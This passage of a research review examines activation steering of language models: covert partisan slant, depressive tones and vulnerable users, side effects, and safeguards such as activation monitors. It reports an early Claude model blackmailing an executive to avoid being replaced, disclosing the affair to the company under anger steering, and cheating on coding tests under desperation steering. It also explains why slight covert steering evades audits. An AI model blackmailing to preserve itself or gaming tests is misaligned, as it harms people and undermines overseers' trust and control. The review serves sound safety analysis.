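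With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or about 0.08 points by the same conversion. A few answers changed much more. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a balanced answer without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. Most of the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

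These results are preliminary, and the audit didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. Neither the audit nor the two studies on voters involved activation steering. Tam claims that models infer a user's politics and slant their answers to match, and the audit supports the second part of that claim for ChatGPT, to a small degree. The researchers had no access to the model's activations, so they couldn't check whether a partisan direction caused the slant.

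The audit also shows that an operator who steers gently would be hard to catch. Suppose an auditor compares pairs of answers, one from a suspect service and one from a trusted copy of the same model, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The auditor would need about 800 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1. An individual user would never notice a shift that small. An outside auditor of a closed model has no trusted copy to compare with.

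An operator could also give a model a political slant by accident. Hollbeck and colleagues found that steering Mistral with emotion vectors shifted its answers on policy, so a company that steers a chatbot to sound cheerful might change the chatbot's political answers.

### Depressive language and vulnerable users

A chatbot that writes in a hopeless voice could make a lonely or depressed user feel worse, especially over many conversations. Someone could create such a chatbot on purpose with an open model, or by accident while trying to make a companion app seem more empathetic. Fine-tuning, as in the work of Milano and Marocco, could build the same tendency into weights that other people then download.

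*Psychological Steering in LLMs* suggests that a chatbot's emotional tone may more strongly affect people who are stressed or lonely, trust AI a great deal, or have little digital experience. It adds that long use and a humanlike presentation may increase the effect. These concerns are reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure any of them in users.

Two related experiments provide some evidence, but neither shows whether steered depressive language harms users. Onysk and Huys measured a change in people's mood, but it was brief, and a diary entry caused it, not a chatbot. Diallo and colleagues asked readers which emotions they saw in steered text, not how the text made them feel.

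Researchers can't ethically run a direct test, which would expose people at risk to text expected to be harmful. They could start with healthy adults who know what to expect, use short conversations and measure mood before and after. That would still reveal little about the effects on someone who talks to a companion app every night.

### Side effects of emotional steering

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* also has the broadest comparison of side effects. The researchers used prompts, fine-tuning and vectors to steer four models (two Llama 3.1 models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B) toward emotions and personality traits. The table shows some of the emotion results for the smaller Llama model. GPT-4o judged which emotion each open answer expressed and rated the text from 1 to 5.

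| Method | Open answers with the target emotion | Right emotion chosen from a list | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 75% | 99% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vector at every layer | 92% | 34% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional text | 74% | 47% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected text | 58% | 34% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

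Applying the vector at every layer produced the highest emotion score but nearly incoherent text, so the score can be misleading on its own. Among the methods that kept the text readable, prompting worked best, but vectors gave smoother control over the emotion's intensity.

The researchers then steered the smaller Llama model toward joy or anger and tested its general reliability.

| Task | Joy | Anger |
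|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false claim in the user's question | Worse | Worse |
| Protecting private information | Worse | Somewhat better |
| Avoiding stereotypes and bias | Worse | Little change |

Anger also made the model's language more toxic, as one would expect. The other effects are harder to predict from human psychology. Joy increased the model's bias, although studies of people link prejudice to anger. The researchers think anger may have protected private information because the angry answers were shorter and disclosed less. Among the personality vectors, steering toward agreeableness made the model agree with more stereotypes, while steering toward conscientiousness reduced toxic language.

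Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

Steering toward joy and steering toward anger had very different effects, so researchers cannot assume that a depression vector would be harmless, or guess its side effects from how depressed people behave. They would have to run the same tests on the steered model.

### When an emotion changes what the model does

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) tested whether emotion vectors change a model's choices. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through the model and extracted a vector for each emotion from its activations. They stress that the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

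In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Anthropic reports the following changes under steering, although the accompanying article shows the new rates only in a chart, without giving the numbers.

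| Change to the activations | Effect on blackmail |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More frequent |
| More "calm" | Less frequent |
| Less "nervous" | More frequent |
| Moderately more "angry" | More frequent |
| Much more "angry" | The model revealed the affair to the whole company instead |

The 22 percent blackmail rate comes from a test version, and the released version rarely attempts blackmail. But the experiment shows that an emotion vector can influence a serious decision. The anger result also shows that stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour, so a developer who tested only moderate anger would not have predicted what happened at higher strengths.

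The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. It cheated on the tests more often when steered toward desperation and less often when steered toward calm. When it was steered away from calm, its text was full of capital letters and exclamations. Steering it toward desperation produced just as much cheating, but in some cases its reasoning read as composed and methodical.

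The desperation vector changed what the model did without always changing its tone, so a developer who judges a model steered toward depressive language by how gloomy it sounds might miss changes in its behavior. Lee and colleagues also found that steering toward negativity bias made models choose aggression and deception more often. A simulated patient that only talks can do limited damage, but the same vector could be dangerous in a model that can send emails or edit files.

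Ordinary training can change these activations too. Anthropic found that training Sonnet 4.5 to be an assistant increased the activity of vectors such as "gloomy" and "broody" and reduced that of "enthusiastic". An unsteered model may therefore not be emotionally neutral, so a developer measuring the effect of steering has to compare the steered model with its own unsteered version.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

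Researchers have proposed several safeguards, but most of the evidence concerns the problems they are meant to solve rather than whether they work.

| Safeguard | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Telling users that steering is active | Proposed, not tested |
| Human review | Clinicians have rated prompted patients, but not steered ones |
| Limits on steering strength | High strengths caused failures, but nobody tested a limit in a working service |
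| Rate limits | Not tested |
| Leaving out suicidal content | Used in experiments, not tested as protection for users |
| Safety tests after every change | Found side effects of joy and anger |
| Monitoring activations | Tracked in examples, with no error rate reported |

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* recommends disclosure whenever a chatbot is steered toward an emotion or trait, and consent if the purpose is to persuade. Disclosure would help users of an honest service, but an operator who wants to slant answers secretly won't disclose the steering. A notice may also be too vague to help. A user who reads that a chatbot has an "adjusted tone" has no reason to suspect that its answers on taxes have changed too.

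Human reviewers can miss patterns that appear only across many outputs. The psychologists who rated the TalkDep patients were well placed to notice an unrealistic answer, but someone who reads one interview at a time can't easily see that nearly every patient has the same eight symptoms. Similarly, detecting a slight political slant requires comparing hundreds of answers.

A limit on steering strength is easy to apply, and the screening and over-interpretation studies both give reasons for one. But the limit would have to differ between models, because usable strengths vary widely. Setting it would also require testing for side effects as well as fluency, because the model steered toward desperation could cheat while its reasoning looked composed.

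Rate limits, which cap how many requests someone can make in a given time, could slow down a person who uses a steered model to mass-produce partisan posts. They would do little to protect a vulnerable user, who might be affected by a single long conversation. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave out rate limits entirely.

Steering toward depressive language requires safeguards against suicidal content both during research and before release. Bedoui and colleagues kept such content out of their prompts, and Onysk and Huys did not ask their participants to write about it. These choices protect participants and avoid creating a vector for suicidal content. But a depression vector may make such content more likely, because thoughts of death often appear alongside other symptoms in people's writing. Users may also bring up suicide. Before offering a steered chatbot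 to the public, a developer would need to test whether it still recognises a crisis and directs the person to help.

The best-supported practice is to run separate safety tests whenever the steering changes. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* recommends this, and its tests found problems that a check of tone or fluency would have missed. Tests of a political vector should include invented quotations and unrelated topics. Tests of a depression vector should include practical requests, such as questions about medication, where a hopeless tone might come with worse advice.

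Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion vectors during training and use, so that a spike in the "desperate" vector, for example, would prompt a closer look at the output. In its examples, this vector's activation rose as the model considered blackmail or cheating. But the vector also activates for other people's emotions, including those in emails and in stories the model is writing, so a monitor could raise a false alarm when the model is only writing fiction.

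False alarms would be a serious problem even for an accurate monitor. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 leads to misconduct, and the monitor catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Among a million conversations, it would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so the provider would need a second, more careful check.

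Monitoring also depends on the operator's cooperation. Independent inspectors could look for the edit itself if the operator gave them access to the running system. A steering vector that pushes every word in the same direction should be easier to find in the system than in its answers, where an auditor would need hundreds of comparisons to detect a small slant.
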